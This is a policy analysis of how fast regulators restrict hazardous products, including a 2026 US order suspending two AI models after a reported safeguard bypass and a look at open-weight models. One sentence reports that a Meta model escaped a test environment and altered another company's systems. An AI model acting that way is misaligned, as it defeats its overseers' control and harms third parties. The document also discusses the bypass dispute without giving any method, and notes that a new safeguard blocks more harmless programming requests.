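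The models are much faster than the original tests. They combine the results of many automated laboratory tests on cells and proteins, and EPA has run them on more than 1,800 chemicals. The models flagged only 30 of the 191 cases in Groups 1 and 3 (about 16%), so EPA could concentrate on those. But the androgen pathway is much less well defined than the estrogen pathway (TURI, 2026). The models also replace only four of the 11 Tier 1 tests, and in 2023 EPA was still researching alternatives to the Tier 2 studies that establish a harmful dose.

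## Across these regimes, what separated fast action from slow?

Authorities acted fastest when they already had the power to stop an activity on suspicion. They took years when companies could keep selling while officials gathered evidence and defended it. Several cases don't fit this pattern, and the best-documented cases may not be typical.

### Thirteen cases compared

The table runs roughly from the shortest interval to the longest. Some intervals start after the first signal (†), so they understate the decision delay, and others start before it (‡), so they overstate the delay.

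| Case | Signal | Trigger | Who decided | Interval | Measure | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AstraZeneca vaccine, Germany, 2021 | Seven rare blood clots | Discretionary | National government | 4 days from Denmark's suspension† | Suspension | Lifted after four days |
| SARS laboratory, Beijing, 2004 | Sick researchers and a nurse | Discretionary | Chinese officials | 29 days from first illness‡ | Closure | National rules followed |
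| Johnson & Johnson vaccine, US, 2021 | Six rare blood clots | Discretionary | CDC and FDA | 45 days from authorization‡ | Recommended pause | Lifted after ten days, use restricted in 2022 |
| Failing US banks | Capital of 2% or less | Binding | Federal regulators | 90-day limit from that reading† | Receivership or conservatorship | Yes, but losses stayed heavy |
| Gain-of-function research, US, 2014 | Three laboratory accidents | Discretionary | White House and health department | 4 months | Funding pause | Lasted 38 months, then case-by-case review |
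| RotaShield, US, 1999 | 15 bowel obstructions | Discretionary | CDC | 7 months | Postponement | Became permanent |
| Ixchiq, US, 2025 | Serious illness, mainly in older people | Discretionary | FDA and CDC | 11 months | Pause for people 60 and over | Lifted, then full suspension |
| Phenformin, US, 1977 | Deaths from lactic acidosis | Discretionary | Health secretary | 1 year from advisers' vote† | Emergency suspension | Yes |
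| Danish bank buffer, 2017–2019 | Several signs of financial risk | Discretionary | Business minister | 15 months from first recommendation† | Extra capital | Yes, until release in 2020 |
| DCPA, US, 2024 | Hormone disruption in fetal rats | Discretionary | EPA | 2 years from the study† | Emergency suspension | Yes |
| EU chemical restrictions | Evidence of unacceptable risk | Discretionary | Commission and member states | Median 67 months from announcement† | Limits or bans | No overall count |
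| Withdrawn drugs, worldwide | Published report of a side effect | Binding after a finding of harm (US and EU) | Regulators or companies | Median 6 years | Withdrawal | Sometimes reversed |
| Asbestos, US, 1989 | Lung disease and cancer | Binding after a finding of risk | EPA | 10 years from EPA's first notice† | Ban on most products | Largely overturned in 1991 |

The measured delay can depend heavily on the starting point. The first recorded infant with a bowel obstruction after RotaShield fell ill on November 21, 1998, according to a State of Oregon bulletin. The first report arrived in December, and by July 7 there were 15. CDC's delay was almost eight months counted from the first illness, seven months from the first report, or just over a week from July 7. Small differences between rows therefore mean little, but the asbestos ban was slower than the vaccine suspensions from any starting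 point.

The kind of trigger doesn't explain why some regimes acted faster than others. Officials had discretion in the fastest cases and in several of the slow ones. The binding rule for failing banks produces prompt closures, but it relies on a lagging indicator. Authorities can also act when no threshold has been crossed. Of the euro-area countries that announced higher bank buffers in 2018, only France and Slovakia had a credit gap above the 2-point threshold (ECB 2019).

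### Burden of proof and legal power

Regulators seem to act faster when they have less to prove, but moving the burden of proof to the company seems to speed things up only if the product is off the market in the meantime or a deadline forces a decision. CDC and FDA could recommend a pause in vaccination without proving that a vaccine had caused harm, while EPA had to defend its asbestos ban against every milder alternative. A pesticide maker must be able to justify its product at any time, yet EPA still took two years to act on the DCPA study. Companies that want to keep using a chemical on the EU's authorization list also have to make their case, and the whole process has taken a median of more than nine years. In both systems the product normally stays in use until officials decide.

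None of the quick actions required a new law. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department also used an existing power, export controls, to restrict two AI models in June 2026. But agencies rarely or never use many of their powers. The Federal Reserve has never activated its countercyclical buffer, only one health secretary appears to have suspended a drug as an imminent hazard, and EPA went almost 40 years between emergency suspensions of pesticides. Having the power in advance seems nearly essential for acting quickly, but it is far from enough.

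Drug withdrawals offer another test, because regulators in different countries can read the same published reports. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, found that only 43 of the products were withdrawn worldwide, while 179 were withdrawn in just one country. Excluding the worldwide withdrawals, European countries withdrew 309 products and African countries 63. The study cites a World Health Organization finding that 39% of African nations lacked adequate regulatory capacity. However, its comparison assumes that a drug withdrawn in one country should have been withdrawn across the continent, and some of these drugs may never have been sold in the other countries.

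### Temporary measures and control of supply

Most of the fast measures were temporary, at least at first. Officials who expect to reconsider within weeks can act on weaker evidence. The cancer drug Tazverik is an exception, since its manufacturer announced a permanent withdrawal three days after the date of the decisive trial data. Calling a measure temporary also doesn't ensure that it will end soon. Japan suspended its recommendation of the HPV vaccine for almost nine years.

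The Johnson & Johnson pause ended quickly because CDC's advisers held two emergency meetings and voted 10–4 to resume vaccination, according to MacNeil, Su and colleagues (2021), in *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices*. The advisers had an estimate that resuming would prevent 586 to 1,435 deaths from COVID-19 over six months and cause about 26 cases of the clotting disorder. Officials could return the vaccine to clinics within days, but they could not restore demand for it. The share of Americans willing to take it had fallen from 49% before the pause to 19% by April 19.

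Governments also moved quickly when they controlled the supply. They distributed the COVID-19 vaccines, NIH owned the Fort Detrick laboratory it closed in 2025, and the White House could withhold the government's own research money. RotaShield fits only partly, because a private company sold it, but pediatricians followed CDC's advice. Control over supply helps only if whoever has it wants to stop. Merck could have stopped selling rofecoxib at any time, but took nearly four years after the first worrying trial was published.

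### Visible harm and money

Vaccine injuries were easier to notice than rofecoxib's heart attacks. *Post-marketing withdrawal of anti-obesity medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* found a similar contrast among diet drugs. The median time from launch to the first report was 5.5 years for heart damage and 15 years for drug abuse, though differences in the drugs' ages may explain part of the gap.

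Visible harm seems to speed up detection more than it speeds up the decision to act. Eight of the diet drugs worked in a similar way, and seven of those were withdrawn mainly because of heart damage. The median time from first report to withdrawal for the eight was one year, but a quarter of them took 12 years or more. Onakpoya and colleagues also found that, across all 462 withdrawn products, quicker reports did not lead to quicker withdrawals. Asbestos is the clearest example of visible harm not bringing fast action, because scientists had established its main dangers more than 20 years before EPA's ban. At the other extreme, CDC halted work at the Army's Fort Detrick laboratory in 2019 before anyone was known to be hurt.

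Money explains some of the resistance to restrictions. EPA acted on thousands of new chemicals, which had no customers yet, but on only five existing chemicals or groups in 40 years. Denmark gave banks about a year's notice before raising their capital buffer but released it immediately, and banks had objected only to the increase. Yet Merck withdrew a major drug worldwide once a placebo-controlled trial showed the danger, and EPA was slow to act on DCPA even though it was only a single weedkiller.

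Who pays for a restriction may matter more than how much it costs. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* points out that the costs of prevention are usually tangible, immediate and easy to assign, while the costs of inaction are more diffuse and arrive later. A company knows what a ban will cost it, but the people the ban would protect often don't know that they would benefit.

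These explanations overlap too much to separate using 13 hand-picked cases. The COVID-19 vaccine suspensions, for example, combined an unusual injury, a temporary measure, existing powers and government control of supply. Comparisons within one system are more informative because they hold the officials and the law roughly constant. Under REACH, adding a chemical to the candidate list takes about six months, while restricting one takes more than five years and requires far more evidence. This supports the view that speed depends heavily on what officials must establish before they act.

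### Programs that plan to learn

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for US programs designed to respond to new evidence. To qualify, a program had to both commit in advance to reconsidering its rules and gather new facts for that purpose. They assembled 32 candidates from a 1996 legal survey, government-wide reform efforts, and suggestions from lawyers and officials.

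Only five candidates qualified, covering air pollution, aviation safety, drug safety, human nutrition and animal nutrition. Six of those rejected were promises to review rules every few years, which the researchers could not confirm anyone had kept. Some agencies changed rules without collecting new evidence, and others collected evidence but left their rules unchanged. EPA's reviews under the Toxic Substances Control Act also did not qualify.

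All five programs separated the people who assess the evidence from those who change the rules. In aviation, for example, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes, and a different agency certifies aircraft. Congress made the board independent in 1975, after cargo doors failed on some DC-10 airliners and critics accused officials of resisting the board's recommendations. The board has since issued more than 10,000 recommendations on all forms of transportation, and the responsible authorities have carried out over 80% of them.

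McCray and colleagues found that agencies rarely wanted such systems for themselves. Officials feared looking inconsistent and said they barely had the resources to write new rules, let alone revisit old ones. The researchers also suspected that companies prefer a stable rule, even a poor one, and that public-interest groups worry about having to argue the same issues repeatedly. Congress requires EPA to review its air pollution standards every five years. EPA has often missed that deadline and began several reviews only after being sued, but the reviews have led it to tighten some standards and relax others.

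The search was informal, and the researchers called it preliminary. It showed that such programs can exist, but it didn't test whether they respond faster than ordinary ones. Oye (2016), in *Lessons of the Past*, later added cautionary cases, including the American response to mad cow disease. These help correct a list made up only of good examples, but the sample still isn't representative.

Nie and Schultz examined eight plans for federal lands and wildlife, chosen because they used triggers. They concluded that most were closer to contingency planning than to learning from experience, because an agency would respond to a change without understanding what had caused it. They recommended making enforceable commitments with timelines and deciding at the outset who would conduct and pay for the monitoring. But their review was qualitative and had no comparison group, so it can't show whether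 plans with triggers protect wildlife better than plans without them.

### Missed alarms and false ones

The European Environment Agency's first collection of case studies, published in 2001, covered 14 hazards. Its earliest warnings were the first reports of radiation injuries in 1896 and of asbestos disease in 1898. Each case study covers when the first plausible warning came, what people did about it, and the advantages and disadvantages of acting, according to slides from CHE (2013), an environmental health network. The cases show that officials can have credible warnings for decades and still not act. But the hazards were already well known for causing harm, so the collection can't show how often an early warning turns out to be right.

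The European Environment Agency's second collection added an analysis of false alarms. It also included five stories in which a quick response to a warning had brought benefits, PreventionWeb reported.

Critics of precaution argue that these accounts neglect the harm restrictions do. John Graham, for example, argued that an unofficial halt to new American nuclear plants after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident deepened the country's dependence on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner reply that orders had begun to collapse years earlier because of rising costs and weak demand for electricity. RotaShield is a stronger example for the critics. Its withdrawal in the United States set back efforts to protect children in Africa and Asia, according to *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost* (Bhan and Green, 2011). The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* attributes much of the opposition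 to precaution to vested interests and to scientists who demand very strong evidence, but that does not address the harm done by withdrawing RotaShield.

The 88 alleged false alarms that Hansen and Tickner reviewed came from searches for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and from interviews with experts. Most came from a few books and articles by critics of regulation. Hansen and Tickner accepted only four as false alarms.

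Their definition excluded several kinds of harmful mistake. They counted a scare only if the government regulated in response, so they excluded the false claim that the measles-mumps-rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism, although it led many British parents to refuse the vaccine. They also did not count adding a chemical to a list of concern, so the EU's candidate list could never produce a false alarm by their definition. Two of the four cases they accepted were not restrictions. The swine flu case was the vaccination program, and the corn blight case was a decision to plant more corn.

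Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced, but measuring how often restrictions are false alarms would require a list of all restrictions, including those nobody complained about.

### Why famous cases mislead

Suppose regulators receive 100 correct warnings. They act on 80 within a year but take ten years to act on the other 20, which end in disaster. Historians write about all 20 disasters but only five of the quick responses, because little happened in the other 75. Readers of those 25 histories would conclude that regulators are slow 80% of the time, when the true figure is 20%.

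Other omissions make regulators look faster than they are. A study of withdrawn drugs leaves out dangerous drugs that haven't been withdrawn, so its median excludes the longest delays. The table has the same problem, because nearly every row describes a case that ended in a restriction.

Harm that a restriction prevents is also hard to record. CDC can list the safety failures it found at Fort Detrick in 2019, but nobody can say whether they would have led to an infection. A restriction imposed early enough to prevent harm may therefore look like an overreaction.

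Hindsight also makes warnings seem clearer than they were. The scare about the MMR vaccine began in 1998 with a study of 12 children, and health agencies were right to keep recommending the vaccine. A year later CDC postponed RotaShield after 15 reports of illness, and it was right about the risk. The evidence on RotaShield was better because the illnesses clustered within days of a dose, but officials could not have told from the number of cases alone which warning to believe. If the MMR study had been correct, historians would probably cite it today as an early warning that officials ignored.

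Random sampling can reduce some of these biases. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, compiled 2,878 distinct risks from published lists, drew 100 at random, and compared how strictly Europe and the United States had regulated each from 1970 to 2004. On average, they found no significant difference, although prominent disputes, such as the one over genetically modified food, had led many people to think of Europe as more cautious. They did find some evidence of a modest shift toward stricter European rules after about 1990. Most of the lists came from academic research on how people perceive risk, so the sample still missed hazards that nobody had thought to ask about. The study also did not measure how soon rules followed a warning, and nobody seems to have drawn a similar sample to do so.

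## What happened when the US government restricted two AI models in June 2026?

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two newest AI models. Anthropic switched them off for everyone less than five hours later. The department had acted without any published threshold, and it lifted the order on June 30. In August the White House finished a voluntary testing framework for future models and exempted American models with open weights from it.

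### From launch to shutdown

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems or run important infrastructure. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considered good enough at hacking to be dangerous without safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer so that the selected organizations could find and fix weaknesses in their own software.

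Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 that week and found a way around some of its safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the problem to White House officials on a call about something else, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). The officials suggested that Jassy tell the Treasury secretary, which he did that day. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

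Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order required a license before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone by about 10 p.m. Its older models stayed available.

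The government said it was concerned that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards and that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

### Two accounts of the dispute

David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Amodei refused, and that the government issued the order reluctantly, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Another official said Anthropic had released the model knowing that someone might bypass the safeguards, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

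Anthropic replied that the government had approved the release, and that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only minor software flaws. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to the report.

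Anthropic and US officials were partly arguing about different risks. Anthropic described what this bypass allowed, while officials seem to have worried about what the model could do if its safeguards failed more badly. One official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not reach the level Mythos had set. A minor bypass can indicate that a more serious one exists, and Anthropic said that probably no developer could prevent every bypass.

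Politics may also have played a part. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Sacks denied that the order was connected to earlier disputes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* (2026). Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. By then, Anthropic had added about 50 organizations to a list of Mythos users that the government had approved. If the Post's report is right, Amazon's warning was not the only cause of the order.

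Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reported that he said such assessments came from another Commerce office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, that office later tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

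### The terms of the lifting

On June 26, the Commerce Department let approved organizations use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later, the department withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new safeguard, which it said blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The safeguard also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

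Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter ending the controls listed three commitments by Anthropic, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic would look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. It also announced that it would give officials earlier access to its most capable models and provide computing power for government tests.

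Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported that Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter included no criteria for doing so and no guarantee of notice, a hearing or an appeal.

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google also began drafting a common scale for how serious a bypass is. Scores would depend on how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack takes, and how easily others could find the method. By Anthropic's account, the June bypass would score low on the first criterion, so the company has an interest in the result. But without an agreed scale, officials and developers will have the same argument about the next bypass.

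### How fast each step was

| Step | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Release to Amazon's warning to the government | 2 days |
| Warning to order | About 1 day |
| Order to shutdown | Less than 5 hours |
| Order to partial approval | 14 days |
| Order to full lifting | 18 days |

Amazon's report was the signal, and the trigger was discretionary. According to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross called senior officials together. The commerce secretary signed the order. The detection delay was about two days and the decision delay about one, faster than any of the vaccine suspensions described earlier. But if the National Security Agency had been asking for controls before the release, the decision took longer than the table shows.

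An earlier, weaker signal came from testing before Fable 5's release. The US and British governments and several private groups tested the model's safeguards, and none found a method that defeated them across the board. But Anthropic disclosed on launch day that the British government's AI Security Institute had made progress toward one in a brief test.

No official threshold seems to have existed on June 12. An executive order signed ten days earlier had given three agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and decide which scores would make a model a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). The "Mythos level" that an official mentioned to Axios was not a published standard, and developers could not know whether their next models would reach it.

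The order worked within hours because Anthropic hosted the models and could stop answering requests. Hosting also made the restriction easy to reverse, since Anthropic could add a safeguard and restore access for everyone at once.

It is hard to say whether this was a false alarm. The public evidence suggests that Amazon's bypass posed little additional danger, but most of it comes from Anthropic, and the government has not published its own. The risk of a worse bypass is harder to judge. Anthropic said on June 30 that nobody had found a universal bypass, but the public had been able to use Fable 5 for only three days. The shutdown also created a security risk by taking Mythos 5 away from organizations that were using it to protect their systems.

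### Was the order legal?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a license for a particular export. The department had often used these letters to restrict sales of computer chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called this letter's breadth unprecedented, since it covered every foreign national in the world. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without public comment, and Kessler told Congress that it did not need the interagency review that license applications receive.

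The main legal question is whether using a hosted model counts as an export. Under export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But a Fable 5 user receives answers, not the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, although the order applied to people from every country.

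The government could reply that access to a model gives away some of the technology, because a rival can train its own model on the answers. A partial analogy in the export rules favors Anthropic. Under those rules, giving a program's executable code to a foreigner in the United States doesn't count as an export, even though an expert can, with much work, reconstruct the source code from it.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) found the government's authority plausible but uncertain. Some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology, for example if they helped someone develop controlled software. But the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law didn't cover it. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter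 was on "very shaky legal ground" and might conflict with free-speech protections for published code.

The shutdown went ahead despite these doubts. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, and Anthropic complied while objecting. Another company sued on June 23, a week before Commerce withdrew the order. In Congress, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters instead of public rules that apply equally to everyone.

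### A Chinese release the next day

On June 13, the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) calls the release a response to the order and says Z.ai advertised the model's availability across borders.

Z.ai can't have built the model overnight, so the order could at most have changed the release date or the marketing. The release also doesn't show that GLM-5.2 could replace Fable 5. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) wrote in August that open models did not yet match the most advanced American ones, in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. It is also unclear how many of Anthropic's customers switched. Chinese open-weight models had been gaining users since late 2024, when they handled less than 2% of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests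 to many companies' models. Graylin and Rosenwasser put the Chinese models' 2026 share at about 61% of usage among the top models there.

The release shows that an order to one American company left foreign customers with other options, some of them beyond the order's reach. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that some European lawmakers described Washington's power to cut off access as a "kill switch". The control that made the restriction effective therefore gives foreign customers a reason to prefer weights they can keep.

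### The August testing framework

The White House said it had completed the framework required by the June executive order on time, at the start of August. It showed the framework to leading AI companies on August 4 but did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The text was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Most of what outsiders know therefore comes from unnamed people who had seen or discussed it.

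*White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), published in The Wall Street Journal, reported that the framework applies to closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, as measured by benchmarks. Their developers are supposed to submit them for testing before release, and the government may have access for up to 30 days. People familiar with the plan expected it to apply to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but perhaps not to Meta or SpaceX. They also warned that companies and officials might disagree about what "state-of-the-art" means. Keeping the benchmarks secret makes them harder to game but prevents outsiders from checking whether officials apply them consistently.

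Participation is voluntary, and the executive order says it doesn't create a licensing requirement. But Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate. In late June, OpenAI had delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, without an order, and given the model only to a small group of vetted partners.

### Should open-weight models be exempt?

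Ramkumar wrote that the exemption covered open models from US companies, while Dahlkamp and colleagues wrote that it covered open models in general. Both reported that the framework focuses on American developers, so Chinese models may fall outside it either way.

*US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, an industry group, to defend open models against possible restrictions on Chinese ones. Supporters of open weights argue that they increase competition and let small companies adapt a model to their own needs. Opponents of reviewing open models often argue that testing their safeguards is pointless because anyone can remove them after downloading the weights. Enforcement is another problem, since a US ban might stop law-abiding Americans from downloading a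 model while people elsewhere continued to do so.

MacCarthy, who opposes the exemption, replies that people can also defeat the safeguards of closed models, and that US law can reach the websites and cloud companies that distribute or run open ones. The first reply overlooks that a closed model's host can notice misuse and cut off the user. MacCarthy's example of Meta is more persuasive. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got out of a test environment and altered another company's systems, and Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. It would be odd to excuse the newer model from testing because Meta decided to publish its weights.

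The exemption matters only for open models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, because weaker models would not qualify for testing anyway. A test before release would be most valuable for such a model, because nobody could withdraw it afterwards. There may be no such model yet. But if "state-of-the-art" means close to the best available, the standard rises as closed models improve. An open model could then match what Fable 5 could do in June 2026 and still not qualify for testing, even if the White House dropped the exemption.

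## Which lessons carry over to open model weights?

Earlier regulators' lessons about acting before release carry over to open weights, but their lessons about withdrawing a product mostly don't. A health agency can stop injections within a day, while nobody can switch off a model that other people have downloaded. Regulators also have little time to stop a release. The AI researcher Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model in early December 2026 had appeared only 64 days after the first closed model with the same score.

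### How open weights differ from earlier products

| Product | Can authorities stop supply? | Can they recall copies? | Can they trace harm to it? | Can one government control the maker or its market? | Do substitutes exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Yes | Unused stock | Sometimes | Yes, at home | Often |
| Vaccines | Yes | Unused doses | Often, if the injury is unusual and prompt | Yes, at home | Sometimes |
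| Industrial chemicals | Yes | Not from the environment | Rarely | Yes, at home | Often, though some are also harmful |
| Altered viruses | Yes, by closing the laboratory | Not after an escape | Sometimes | Only over its own laboratories | Sometimes, as safer experiments |
| Hosted AI models | Yes, within hours | Users hold no copies | Often, from the host's records | Usually | Yes |
| Open weights | Only in part | No | Rarely | Only over domestic developers and businesses | Yes, including foreign models |

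Open weights are more like a long-lasting chemical or an escaped virus than a medicine. EPA's second asbestos ban stopped new uses but left the asbestos already in buildings, and a ban on a published model would likewise leave existing copies in use. The number of copies can even grow after the developer stops distributing the model, because anyone with a copy can make more.

Regulators often learn of a drug's side effects because a doctor knows what the patient took and has a reason to report the injury. The victim of a fraudulent email rarely knows whether a model wrote it, or which one, and the fraudster won't report it. A company that hosts a model can search its records for the account responsible, but running a downloaded model leaves no such record.

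Even lawful use is hard to count. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee reported that American companies widely use Chinese open-weight models, but that much of this use is hard to track. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), one reason is that Airbnb and DoorDash had paid nothing to the Chinese developers whose models they were running, so spending figures are a poor measure of use. A regulator watching for harm would have few reports to count and no reliable number of users to compare them with.

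National regulators also have less control over open weights than over drugs. A drug regulator can keep a foreign medicine out of pharmacies even if it has no power over the maker, because patients mostly buy from licensed sellers. Weights can be downloaded across borders. On the index Raschka used, the best open-weight model on December 3 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323. A US ban on publishing weights would have stopped Ergo's release, but everyone could still have downloaded the more capable Kimi model.

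Substitutes made some vaccine pauses easier. Substitute models similarly help lawful users of open weights, but they also help the people officials want to stop. Doctors replace a drug that damages the liver with one that doesn't, whereas a criminal who loses access to one hacking model looks for another that does the same damage.

### What a late restriction can still do

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Hosting platforms are one such chokepoint. NTIA suggested that the government could require them to remove restricted weights or offer them only in certain cases, which would stop casual users better than determined ones.

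Companies that rent out computing power are another chokepoint, because the strongest open models don't fit on ordinary computers. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights, which need roughly a terabyte of memory at one byte each. But *Open-weight models*, a collection of estimates by the research group Epoch AI, includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the leading models within a year. If the best open-weight model trails the leading models by four months, control over cloud companies might matter for about eight months before a home computer can run a model that matches it.

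Officials can also restrict commercial users, who have lawyers, contracts and a reason to obey, but they need time to replace a model. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, according to IANS. The House committees fear a repeat of what happened with Huawei and ZTE. Another congressional committee warned about the two companies' network equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was affordable, and removing it later cost billions of dollars.

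Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the committees therefore want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Such a rule could reduce dependence on these models and protect business software from hidden flaws. It would do little to stop criminals from using downloaded copies, since they have no federal contracts to lose.

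A restriction that arrives too late for one model can still stop a more capable successor. In February 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model released six months later could handle tasks

2^(6 / 4.7) ≈ 2.4 times as long.

The institute (AISI) said that two models released after that estimate had exceeded even this trend. Missing one release would therefore be a poor reason to give up on the next, at least when the same government has authority over the developer.

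### A timing example

Raschka counts back from the day an open-weight model's weights became public to the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as well. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level. By December 3 no open-weight model had done better, so the lag had grown to 93 days, the newest estimate of how far behind open models are. But policymakers had only 64 days to prepare for open models at Fable 5.1's level, because after November 4 it was too late to keep that level of ability out of circulation.

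Suppose Fable 5.1 had possessed an ability too dangerous to publish, and evaluators had needed 30 days to establish this. Officials would then have had

64 − 30 = 34 days

to decide and put a restriction into force. Several earlier restrictions would have missed even the longer limit.

| Precedent | Time taken | Against 64 days | Against 93 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson & Johnson vaccine, authorization to pause | 45 days | 19 days to spare | 48 days to spare |
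| RotaShield, first report to postponement | About 7 months | About 5 months late | About 4 months late |
| Bank capital buffer, maximum usual notice | 12 months | About 10 months late | About 9 months late |
| Drugs launched after 1960, median from first report to withdrawal | 3 years | Almost 3 years late | Almost 3 years late |

Only the Johnson & Johnson pause meets the deadline, and conditions were favorable. American officials already knew what kind of injury to look for, and a recommendation was enough to stop vaccinations. The capital buffer's notice period alone is longer than the deadline allows, even without the time needed to detect a boom and decide what to do. But banks get a long notice because they have to raise money or change their lending. Officials could give far less notice to a developer that hasn't released its model, because it has no users to move elsewhere, much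 as the maker of a new chemical has no customers yet.

Testing closed models before their release would give officials more time. The White House's August framework reportedly gives the government access to some closed models up to 30 days before the public gets them. Had officials used all 30 days for Fable 5.1, they would have had 94 days instead of 64. Companies may also have private models that reached the same level earlier, which wouldn't be reflected in Raschka's public dates.

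But speed wouldn't have been enough in this case, because the United States had no direct authority over Moonshot. The inequality shows whether a restriction could arrive in time, assuming someone has the power to impose it.

### Watching closed models works only if the lag holds

Closed models can give early warning if open ones trail them by a fairly predictable interval. Recent estimates of that interval vary a lot. Epoch AI estimated an average lag in general ability of about three months in October 2025 and four months in early 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) calculated 4.4 months from the length of tasks that models can complete. US government evaluators found DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

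AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier at hacking in July 2026, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The institute had models attempt 70 short tasks and attack simulated computer networks. In October, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put the Chinese model GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The gap may have stopped narrowing, or the two organizations' tests may measure different things.

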